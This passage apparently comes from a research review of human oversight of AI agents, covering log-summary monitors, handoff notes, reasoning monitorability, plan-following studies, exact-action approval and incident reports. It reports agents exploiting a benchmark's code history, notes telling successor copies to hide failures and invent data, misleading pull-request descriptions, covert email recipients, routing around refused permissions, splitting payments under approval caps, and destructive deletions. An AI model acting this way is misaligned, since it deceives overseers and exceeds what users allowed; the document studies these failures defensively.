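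Layered summarizing improved detection by up to 13%, with a larger gain for the newer monitor. If the 13% applies to the newer monitor, its detection rate rose from 77% to either about 87% (a relative increase) or 90% (an increase in percentage points).

These rates don't measure false alarms, because every task was malicious. The instructions were also openly harmful. One was to "stealthily" copy a user's pictures for "unauthorized exfiltration", and a monitor given only the copying commands classified them as benign. Any summary that preserved the instruction would make such a case easy to catch. In the invoice job, the user's request is innocent, so a summary of the request would not reveal the danger.

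Extra explanation can also mislead a monitor. One agent's task was to overheat a computer until it shut down. A monitor that saw the agent's reasoning mistook the run for a legitimate stress test, but flagged it when shown only the commands.

### A compressed guide beside the full log

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRACE* against judging a run from a compressed log alone, because compression discards details that may determine the verdict. In their system, one model compresses the log into 16 lists of numbers, and a second model reads the full log, using these numbers as a guide to what matters. The first model learns what to put in the guide by training on runs labelled safe or unsafe.

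With Qwen3-8B, the system correctly judged 93.4% of runs on R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records, but only 47.9% without the compressed guide. When the researchers replaced the learned part of the compressor with random values, accuracy on another benchmark, ASSEBench, fell from 91.6% to 70.8%, so the guide must contain useful information, not just give the model more room to compute.

The drop to 47.9% without the guide exaggerates the guide's value. The second model's main weights stay fixed during training, and only its final decision layer learns, so removing the guide removes most of what the system has learned. A fairer comparison is with the same model after ordinary training on full logs, which scored 92.4% on R-Judge and 80.2% on ASSEBench. Compared with those scores, the guide added one point on R-Judge and 11 on ASSEBench. Neither comparison measures how well a model would do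 with the guide and no log.

The timing of a summary also seems to matter. Hong and colleagues compared their system, TRACE, with MAGE, a monitor that keeps running notes in text while the agent works. As the researchers lengthened the context to more than 8,000 words, MAGE's safety score fell from about 78% to 55%, while TRACE's fell only from 79% to 76%. Their explanation is that running notes have to leave things out before anyone knows what will matter. In the invoice job, reading a vendor's note looks trivial until the agent starts copying raw rows. A monitor that has to stop an action in time can't wait for the finished log, but it can reread the log so far before each risky step.

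The guide consists of 16 lists of numbers that nobody can read, which is a serious drawback for human overseers. They can't look through it for omissions, as they could with a written record that left out the recipient of an email.

### Removing detail to find odd behaviour

Summaries that leave out detail work better for some purposes. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) look for misbehaviour that nobody has thought to write a rule against. A model describes each of an agent's actions in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. It omits the names of files, functions and projects so that two agents doing the same thing in different programs get nearly the same description.

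A program then places the descriptions on a map, with similar ones close together, and compares groups of runs, such as those by different models. For a group g and a point p on the map, it computes

Δ(p) = f_g(p) − average of f(p) over the other groups,

where f is the density of a group's actions around that point. A high value marks something that one group does much more than the others. A person can click on any point there and read the original action.

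This led Zhong and colleagues to a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the organisers removed. The project's history still contained the original code, and in a distinct cluster of actions, the model MiniMax-M2.5 looked through that history. After the organisers deleted the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to inspect before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating:

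| Test | With two-line descriptions | With the raw text of actions | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 31 | 29 |

The descriptions made a clear difference only on SWE-bench. On the other two tests, the results with raw text varied so much between repetitions that the gap could be due to chance. Without descriptions, actions can cluster by the project the agent was working on rather than by what it was doing.

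Here the gist works better than the details, but its job is to show a reviewer where to look, not to approve a plan. She then judges the original action. The method also needs a comparison group, and it may miss behavior that occurs only once or equally often in every group. "Sent a file by email, for sharing results" would fit the invoice agent's message whether report.csv held totals or raw rows, so the wrong attachment would not stand out on the map.

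The study also includes a case in which a judge saw the details but missed their significance. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent searched a project's history for the solution. The model called the search "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after reading a report of the exploit.

### Permissions that nobody gave

Agents also write summaries for themselves. When a long job fills an agent's context window (the amount of text it can work with at once), the agent writes a handoff note, drops most of the history and continues from the note. In Claude Code, this can drop a limit the user stated. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, asked instead whether notes add rules or permissions that the record doesn't support.

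Chu ran two small open models on simulated office and coding tasks, with a ledger of what each agent was allowed to do. A program flagged suspicious sentences in the notes, and two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 independently checked those notes against the ledger.

| In the handoff note | Qwen3-8B (1,044 notes) | gpt-oss-20b (1,094 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported restriction | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Unsupported permission | 0.1% | 1.3% |

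The true rates may be higher, because nobody read the notes that the program didn't flag. Two people who checked a sample also found more errors than the AI readers did.

In one run, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder, then withdrew his approval two steps later. The agent's note recorded the approval, with a condition about a maintenance window, but left out the withdrawal. Chu restarted the job from that note four times, and the agent renamed the folder in two of those runs. The agent never renamed the folder when Chu replaced the false sentence about the approval with neutral filler.

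Across two sets of such notes, agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original note, 7 of 120 with the false permission removed, and none of 120 with the full history. Chu decided to combine those sets only after seeing some of the results. In a later set, the number fell from 17 of 48 runs to 11 of 48, which could be due to chance. All the improvement in the combined sets came from gpt-oss-20b, and larger models may behave differently.

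Unsupported restrictions mostly waste time, since they make the agent ask for approval it doesn't need. In Chu's preplanned test, removing them made no significant difference. Agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original note and 119 with the restriction removed, but in only 51 with the full history. Many of these notes followed a request that the system had rejected because it named the wrong target. The agent apparently still didn't know the right one, and stating the true permission, including the target, reduced the number of runs with confirmation requests to 43.

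A small change to the agents' instructions prevented most of the unsupported restrictions. Chu replaced "Some actions need approval" with a sentence requiring approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new tasks, the share of notes with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. The new instruction depends on someone having written down every required approval.

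Chu cites an OpenAI report that some models, during training, used handoff notes to tell the next copy of the model to hide failures and invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's notes and 0.27% of another's, and says better grading reduced the rate in later training.

A separate model's record can fail to reveal a violation, but a handoff note can also cause one. A reviewer who reads the note instead of the history will find an approval that seems to cover the action, and so has no reason to object. Chu's results suggest that the current list of permissions should come from the system that enforces them, not from the agent's memory. But when Chu planted a false approval in a note and added the true permissions at the end, unauthorised actions fell only from 53 to 42 of 142 runs.

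### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Some overseers read an account of the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Developers may want to withhold the original reasoning because competitors could train their own models on it and because it can contain dangerous information. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) nevertheless recommends that developers give qualified outsiders "raw, unsummarised reasoning traces".

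Davies and Bearman argue that a model's reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the model needs to reason in text, the text is readable, and it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. A summary can hide a failure to meet any of these conditions. For example, a summary of garbled reasoning can be as fluent as a summary of clear reasoning. Davies and Bearman mention an OpenAI report that printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from some agents' reasoning, presumably because the excerpts were hard to follow. Without the excerpts, a reader could not check the interpretations and would have to trust whoever wrote them.

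Summaries also change nearly all of the original wording, in which a model could in principle hide information. Researchers test for this by paraphrasing the model's reasoning and checking whether the model then does worse at its task. An overseer who has only the summary can't run that test.

The original reasoning is also becoming less informative, which adds to whatever a summary loses. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's statement that its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning. Google DeepMind has called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still describes the reasoning as legible.

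Davies and Bearman want developers to measure how much access to reasoning helps monitors by comparing ones that see only actions, only reasoning, or both. Adding a monitor that sees actions and a summary of the reasoning would show how much of that benefit a summary keeps.

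## Comparisons of stated plans with what agents did

An overseer approving a plan cannot yet check it against a log of what the agent did. In the trip-planning task, a sound plan led to the wrong trip nearly every time. Several larger studies have since compared plans with execution, mostly using agents that were not under attack.

### How often agents keep to their own plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks from four benchmarks. ALFWorld is a simulated household described in text, where an agent might have to find a mug, wash it and put it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified involves fixing bugs in real programs. Each agent first wrote a plan, then chose one action at a time. The plan stayed in view, but nothing forced the agent to follow it.

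The paper's summary reports that on three of the benchmarks, agents preserved the structure of their plans in only 22–45% of runs. The results for each model were:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The summary leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench, so the range for those three benchmarks should be 12–45%. The paper's text and table also differ on WebArena. The text gives 66–69% and an average of under four steps per plan, while the table gives 42–68% and five to seven steps. The table is probably more reliable, since its breakdown by plan length seems to match its totals.

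Agents kept to long plans far less often than short ones. On ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

These figures depend on a strict scoring rule. A program discarded any text in the plan that didn't call for an action, then tried to match each remaining step to something the agent did, by the kind of action and its object. It counted a plan as preserved only if it could match every step in order, though the agent could do other things in between.

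Under this rule, longer plans are preserved less often even if the agent is just as likely to carry out each step. An agent that carries out each step with probability 0.8 preserves a five-step plan 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and a ten-step plan 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). DeepSeek's results on Mind2Web roughly fit this pattern. Gemma's results on ALFWorld fell faster, from 50% to 5% with about two more steps. But length may not be the whole cause, because many of Gemma's longer plans also divided the job into goals and subgoals, and it preserved under 1% of plans of that type.

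Two people also judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and they agreed on only 71%. By chance alone they would have agreed on about 55%, which gives a score, called Cohen's kappa, of

κ = (0.71 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.35,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. It seems that whether an agent followed its plan is often a matter of opinion, and a different reasonable rule could have produced quite different percentages.

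### Departures that do no harm

Departing from a plan is often harmless. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek preserved its plan in 27% of runs but completed the task in 48%. Leaving aside runs that the program couldn't score, at least 21% of runs therefore departed from the plan and still succeeded. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek preserved its plan in 45% of runs but completed the task in 4%, so at least 41% of runs followed the plan and failed.

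Oota and colleagues also had an AI judge rate ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, using only the goal, the available tools and the written plan. The ratings barely predicted success, with correlations no higher than 0.18. Most plans scored near the top, which limits how strong a correlation could be, but the result is still discouraging for anyone hoping to predict outcomes from plans.

Coding agents often get their plan from their developers. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied one such agent, SWE-agent. Its standard instructions tell it to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. They gave the agent the standard plan, no plan or one of six altered plans, and analysed 16,991 runs by four models (the paper's conclusion gives 21,120).

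They scored each run from 0 to 1 by

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

PPC is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at all, POC is the share it carried out in the right order, and PPF falls below 1 if the agent added phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has done half of the phases, in the right order, and added none, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63. Because an agent can score that high without testing anything, the averages under the standard plan, which ranged from 0.72 to 0.92, are less reassuring than they look.

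For two of the four models, runs that fixed the bug followed the plan more closely than runs that didn't. For the other two, the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones, much as a sensible programmer might. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small also ran the project's existing tests without being told to, which is good practice but lowered their scores for following the plan.

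Without a plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs overall, but each fixed between 11 and 34 that it had failed to fix with one. Much of this was luck, and only 4 to 16 per model remained after the researchers excluded bugs whose outcome varied between repeated runs. When they read these cases, they found that the agent had followed the plan by writing a test, got the test wrong, and then kept trying to pass it without making progress. They conclude that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial".

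The results were more worrying for an overseer when the researchers changed the plan. When they removed the step of reproducing the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced it anyway. When they moved that step after the patch, Devstral-small still tended to do it first. Both models probably learned this routine in training. Following it did no harm here, but a person who deletes a step from a plan can't count on the agent to skip it. Felder and colleagues cite this study when they warn that plans are not "guarantees of faithful execution".

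These studies measure whether departing from the plan helped the agent finish, but a departure can help and still break a rule. For example, Claude was trying to finish its task when it attempted to publish a report on a public site after an upload failed. The four phases that Liu and colleagues scored are also so broad that an agent could go through them in order and still write a patch that opens a security hole.

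### Whether a plan loses its influence

Liu and colleagues suspected that an agent pays less attention to its plan as error messages and file contents pile up after it. When they repeated the plan every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs. It is less clear whether the reminders worked by making agents follow the plan. Compliance rose slightly for DeepSeek-V3 and hardly changed for two other models, and in DeepSeek-R1's failed runs it dropped from 0.72 to 0.42. On a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average, though that comparison covers only 31 bugs.

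Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for the plan's influence inside the model. They replayed each run twice with identical actions and results, once with the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan and once without. Before each action, they compared the model's internal activations in the two versions, h_A and h_B, using

1 − cos(h_A, h_B),

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. For Llama-3.1-70B on 80 ALFWorld tasks, the difference averaged 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second, a 4.1-fold drop. A smaller Llama model showed a similar drop. In a small exploratory test of Qwen3, the difference grew as the run went on, so the pattern isn't universal.

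The researchers stress that the drop doesn't show that Llama forgot the plan. After the first action, both versions contain a move that came from the plan. If an agent has just carried a potato to the microwave, the next step is fairly obvious even if the agent can no longer read the plan.

In a separate test, they cut the agent's history down to its basic instructions and the last four messages. Success fell from 57% to 22%, or to 21% when they also kept the plan. The agent presumably needed to know what it had already done and where it had seen things. The researchers no longer had the results for individual tasks, so they couldn't calculate the uncertainty, and Llama 3.1 is an old model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume an agent will stay on course just because the approved plan stays in its memory.

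### Software that enforces the plan

Instead of reminding the agent, a developer can have a program hand it the planned steps one at a time. Oota and colleagues built four such programs, or executors:

- The fixed executor takes a complete plan and never revises it.
- The sequential executor lets the agent revise the remaining steps after each one.
- The hierarchical executor divides the job into subgoals and gives them to separate workers.
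- The search executor makes up to four alternative plans, runs each from a fresh start, and has an AI judge pick the best run.

DeepSeek completed the following shares of tasks:

| Benchmark | Plan in view, not enforced | Fixed plan enforced | Executor the agent chose | Best single executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48% | 56% | 72% | 92% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36% | 37% | 42% | 44% (hierarchical) |
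| WebArena | 47% | 37% | 46% | 58% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% (search) |

The paper's main result, a rise from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, applies to the best executor, which the researchers identified by trying all four on every task. When the agent chose the executor, it reached 72%. Three attempts without a plan, judged in the same way, reached 53%, so search's several attempts explain only part of its lead. A bigger problem for everyday use is that search needs a fresh start for each attempt, which is easy in a simulated kitchen but impossible once an agent has sent a real email.

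The fixed executor, which can't change its plan, is closest to what an overseer expects when she approves one. Enforcing a fixed plan helped somewhat on ALFWorld, made almost no difference on SWE-bench and lowered DeepSeek's score on WebArena by ten points. An agent held to its plan gets stuck when a website doesn't work as expected.

Enforcement keeps the steps in the planned order but doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish them. The program determines the order, so the researchers didn't measure whether enforced runs kept to it. Within the limit of 24 actions, DeepSeek completed every step of its fixed plan in 59% of ALFWorld tasks and 1% of SWE-bench tasks. An agent could follow the approved order and still leave the user without a website, if it took down the old one and ran out of actions before putting up the new one.

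The agent still decides how to carry out each step, so enforcing the invoice plan wouldn't keep the raw rows out of the report.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Reviewers respond to the descriptions that agents write for their pull requests, so it matters how often these are wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents in popular open-source projects. They gave each a similarity score,

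s = 0.3s_s + 0.4s_f + 0.3s_t.

Here s_s measures whether the length of the description matches the amount of code changed, s_f whether the agent changed the kinds of files it mentioned, and s_t whether the wording fits the type of task. A total score below 0.61 counted as a mismatch. Suppose an agent claims to have added tests but changed no test file, and it scores 0.2 for files and 0.8 on the other two measures. Its total is 0.56, so the program flags it.

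The program flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, to set the program's threshold and check its results. In this sample, about 74% of the pull requests the program flagged were clear mismatches, and it found 55% of all the clear mismatches. If those rates held for the whole collection, it would contain around 550 clear mismatches, or 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the sample to cover the full range of scores, so it wasn't typical of the collection.

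The score can't detect the kind of mismatch that would worry an overseer most. For example, if the description is "Email invoice totals to the auditor" but the code emails the raw rows, the description could still be right about the length, the files and the type of task.

The researchers classified 432 pull requests with partial or clear mismatches by type of mismatch. In 45%, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made. In 22%, it didn't mention significant changes it had made, and in 19% the description was generic or unfinished. The omissions seem the most dangerous, because a reviewer who looks for a promised change will notice that it's missing but has no particular reason to look for one the agent never mentioned.

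Projects accepted 28% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the others. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 flagged requests. Projects accepted only eight of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%.

The correlation doesn't show that bad descriptions cause rejection. Some of the flagged pull requests had placeholder text such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent opens a pull request describing what it means to do and then fails to do it, the project will close the request because it contains nothing useful. The unfinished work would explain both the mismatch and the rejection. The association remained after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but they had no measure of code quality. The figures support treating a mismatch as a warning sign, but they can't show whether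 reviewers noticed the mismatches, including those in the 115 flagged requests that projects accepted.

The evidence on review time is weaker. Accepted requests with a mismatch took 55.8 hours to merge on average, compared with 16.0 for the others. However, the breakdown by agent covers only 112 of the 115, and their average is about 34 hours, so three very slow requests apparently account for much of the difference. The hours also include time when nobody was looking at the code. Flagged requests received slightly fewer reviews and comments, so there is no sign that reviewers worked harder on them.

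### Approving the exact action

If an agent's description may be wrong and its plan may change, an overseer can approve the action itself. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a system that works as follows:

1. The agent submits an action, with its exact arguments, to a separate program that it can't alter.
2. The program stores the action and shows it to the user from the stored copy. The agent's own explanation appears separately, marked as untrusted.
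3. If the user approves, her phone signs a digital fingerprint of the stored action.
4. The program carries out the stored copy. If the agent comes back with a different recipient or amount, the fingerprint no longer matches. The program refuses, and the agent has to ask again.

In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly copied an outsider. Fifteen AI models acting as approvers all approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, but all refused it when they saw a display generated from the stored action. Across 23 attacks, the display raised the catch rate from 30% to 98%.

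The models also refused 16% of harmless requests with the new display, compared with none before. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The messages contained placeholder text, and the approvers objected to sending it. Without those cases, the rate would have been 2%.

The fingerprint solves a different problem from the display by tying each approval to a particular action. Attacks that changed the action after approval succeeded every time without this link, and never with the full system. The researchers also tested eight approval mechanisms in toolkits for building agents, and four of them let someone change the action after the user approved it.

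No people took part in these tests, and people may benefit much less. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved many unsafe requests even when they had the exact arguments, though two-thirds of the violations also depended on earlier steps. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. Attacks with a false explanation succeeded against it 54% of the time, with or without the trusted display. Removing the agent's explanation from the screen reduced the success rate to 5%.

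A truthful display of the pending action wouldn't reveal the raw rows in report.csv either. The approval would also have to cover the file's contents, or the agent could rewrite the file after the user's approval.

Approving every exact action also brings back the stream of prompts that plans were meant to replace. As a compromise, the system lets the user approve similar actions in advance, with the recipient fixed and the amount capped. An agent might still wear the user down with requests. This succeeded in 45–60% of trials with a simulated approver, even with limits on how often the agent could ask.

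Approval also doesn't protect against actions that the rules allow without asking. An agent could divide a large payment into several that are each too small to need approval. The system counters this by limiting the number and total value of actions within a period, after which the agent has to ask again. An agent could still stay under the limit by spreading the payments over a longer time. The limit also works only for harm that a program can add up. A program can easily total payments, but it would struggle to work out how much of a supplier's pricing a series of short emails had revealed.

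## Interviews and incident reports from people who use agents

The people in most of these experiments knew a researcher would look at their decisions. At work, people who use agents choose how much of a plan to read, and in interviews many say they read very little.

### What practitioners look for in a plan

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners before designing Waypoint, their tool for reviewing coding agents' plans. Six of the ten skimmed plans, limited their time on them or went straight past them. One read at most a page before accepting. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the change or expected to inspect the result later. One had answered so many confirmation requests that the reply had become automatic: "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

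When practitioners did read a plan, they often checked whether the agent had understood the request and gave less thought to whether the plan would work. A plan can match the request and still fail. One practitioner described a plan that relied on a connection to another system, which was impossible because of a network restriction that another team had documented deep in its wiki. A second practitioner said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

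This may help explain why users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic. The software vendor Hyrax takes this figure to mean that developers read plans carefully but approve individual prompts by reflex. But users could reject this many plans after only skimming them, because a reader can tell within seconds that a plan is for the wrong feature. People who skim would catch plans based on a misunderstanding of the request, but miss those where the agent understood the request and planned to carry it out badly. For example, they would approve the plan to give somebody access to billing data, whichever cloud role the agent intended to assign.

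The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because they covered only ten people from the researchers' professional networks. Six of them admitted to skimming, but the true number may be higher because skimming is slightly embarrassing to admit.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, heard similar accounts from 17 developers in mid-2025. When reviewing finished work, five treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One said, "I don't care what it does in between". Others relied on tests, or trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to check its work. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works".

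Many of these developers also worked hard on plans before the agent started. They broke jobs into small pieces, argued with the agent about its design and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. Developers who help write a plan in this way know more than its gist. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and nearly all used agents several times a week for fairly small tasks. People who have less experience or give agents longer tasks may well understand less of what they approve.

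### A screen for reviewing plans

Waypoint is meant to expose the weak points of a polished plan. Each plan lists the agent's assumptions and marks whether the agent saw evidence for each one in the code, took it from a named source, intends to test it later or has no support for it. The plan also lists what the agent could not inspect, which might have helped with the network restriction. The agent had never read the rule, but it could have reported that it had no access to the other team's wiki, and that might have prompted a reviewer who knew the network to ask.

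Felder and colleagues asked 16 developers to plan two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Separate comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
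| Of these, about tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Of these, about what the software must do | 7 | 15 |
| Of these, about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan alone, out of 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |

Review, including the agent's revision time, took more than twice as long with Waypoint, although participants asked for 21 rounds of revision with each tool. They used the extra time fairly well, asking for more tests and correcting more of the required behaviour.

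The evidence that they understood the plans better is weaker. Fifteen of the 16 chose Waypoint as the tool that gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a short quiz did not differ significantly. Similarly, in the studies of finished tasks, better screens raised people's confidence more clearly than their accuracy. The quiz was crude, though, with only three questions, two of them about the program's code in general. The researchers also planted no errors in the plans, so the study did not test whether ten more minutes of review would catch more dangers.

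### What the agents did with the accepted plans

Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help. Every implementation passed all the researchers' tests, 15 for one feature and 13 for the other. Another 16 implementations that agents wrote without a plan also passed them all, so planning and review made no difference by this measure. But the tests covered the database and the server, not the screens users see. One agent stopped after the server work, left out the web and mobile changes in its approved plan, and still passed every test.

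In a more telling check, the researchers traced 51 changes that participants themselves had requested, from the accepted plans into the code. Agents followed 31 of 33 requests with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with ordinary plan mode. Six of the seven requests missed in ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or working in small steps. One participant had asked the agent to copy the original request into the plan so that it could compare the finished work with every requirement. The accepted plan listed this comparison as its last step, but the agent never did it.

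These requests came from only 13 people. Waypoint also instructs the agent to record evidence for each item on a checklist, which probably explains much of the gap. Still, the result is a concern for anyone who approves a plan partly because it ends with "verify the result". That check may be the step the agent is most likely to skip, and the finished code can look the same without it.

Waypoint's own records need some caution too, because the agent that did the work also wrote them. The agent marked 161 of the 210 checklist items as complete. The other 49 needed a person's judgement, and nobody looked at them during the study.

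### Plan approval at Atlassian

Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, give figures from everyday use. They studied HULA, a coding agent based on GPT-4 that engineers at the software company Atlassian used inside Jira, its program for tracking tasks. HULA proposes which files to change and how. The engineer can edit the plan, and HULA writes the code only after she approves it. Over two months in 2024, tasks progressed as follows:

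| Stage | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer submitted the code for review | 95 | 25% |
| Engineers merged the code | 56 | 59% |

Engineers using HULA approved 82% of its plans but submitted only a quarter of the resulting code. In a survey of 109 engineers who had used HULA to generate code, only 41% agreed that its planned changes matched the task description, although some of the others were neutral.

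Approving a plan carried little risk for these engineers, because they would see the code next and could throw it away, and colleagues would review anything they kept. Approval therefore mostly meant that they were willing to see what code HULA produced. Engineers could also correct a plan before approving it, so some of the approved plans were better than the ones HULA first proposed. For these reasons, the 82% approval rate is weak evidence of either carelessness or good planning, though Takerngsaksiri and colleagues take it as a sign that HULA plans effectively.

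For the same reasons, this figure is hard to compare with Claude Code's. If a request for changes counts as a rejection in Claude Code, the 39% may include users who would have edited the plan in HULA.

### Permission requests, by people's own account

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners about approving single actions. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything".

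People probably overstate how careful they are. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 48% who said they read the requests carefully. The researchers had no logs to check either answer against. They also recruited partly through Reddit and LinkedIn, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about agents.

The answers are more useful for showing where people try to direct their attention. Of the respondents, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. For read-only access, 98% were more willing to grant it than other kinds. These rules are sensible, but they depend on recognising the kind of request, and they don't establish what the agent will do with the permission. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change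 one project, and it changed others as well. After another interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

People may not actually slow down when it matters. Hyrax reports that the testers in Anthropic's trial blocked roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

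### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints show what can happen when review fails, but not how often it fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked users' files, or had flaws that could allow this. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

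User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the action would do (the two groups overlap). In most of the 105, then, nobody reviewed the action, so we can't learn from those cases whether a reader would have noticed the danger. The 31 are closer to the problem of judging a plan by its gist. Failures in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports, and the model's own mistakes to 168, so a better reader would be only part of the solution.

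The sample leans heavily towards failure. The researchers found 205 of the reports among GitHub issues, where people report faults and don't usually mention that they read a plan and stopped a bad deletion. Dramatic losses are probably overrepresented too. Harm that the user never noticed can hardly appear unless a security researcher demonstrates it.

### A routine command with hidden effects

One of the reports about uninformative prompts concerns the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine because developers have long used it to install Python packages. The prompt shows the whole command but not the contents of setup.py, the file it runs. That file could contain anything, and a user who approves the command authorises its code without having seen it.

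Zhong and colleagues give a fuller, hypothetical example. An agent runs "cargo build", the usual command for building a program written in Rust. The program depends on several packages by other people, one of them malicious. That package's build script runs automatically, reads the user's SSH key (a file that can give access to other computers) and changes the settings that load whenever she opens a terminal. She had approved a prompt that showed "cargo build". If the build succeeds, neither she nor the agent has an obvious reason to look further.

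Kodathala and colleagues' system ties approval to the exact command, but that wouldn't help her, because the computer runs exactly the command she approved. The command is a summary of what the computer will do, and it leaves out the dangerous part. An expert would know that building a program can run other people's code, but would have to open the packages to find out what that code does.

Zhong and colleagues' answer is YoloFS, a file system that lists the files each command affected and holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects. In the other three, they left the changes in place because the changes seemed to fit the task. The user could still reject those changes at the end if she noticed them. YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone.

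### Incidents without an approved plan

The best-known accidents involved even less review. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, list four from 2025 and 2026:

- Google's Antigravity reportedly deleted a user's entire D drive while approving its own actions in "Turbo mode".
- Amazon's agent Kiro deleted a production environment, meaning the live system that customers use.
- A coding agent in Cursor deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, with no prompt to a person.
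- An OpenClaw agent deleted a researcher's emails despite explicit instructions not to.

Their account mentions no human-approved plan in any of the four accidents. The accidents are a good reason to have some review, but they provide little evidence about whether reviewing only the gist is enough. They also don't show that approved plans rarely cause harm, because somebody who has lost a database will describe the command that deleted it and may not mention a plan they clicked through an hour earlier.

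In one file report that comes closer, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had agreed to a reasonable purpose, removing duplicates, but the protection they turned off also covered everything else.

### When skimming makes sense

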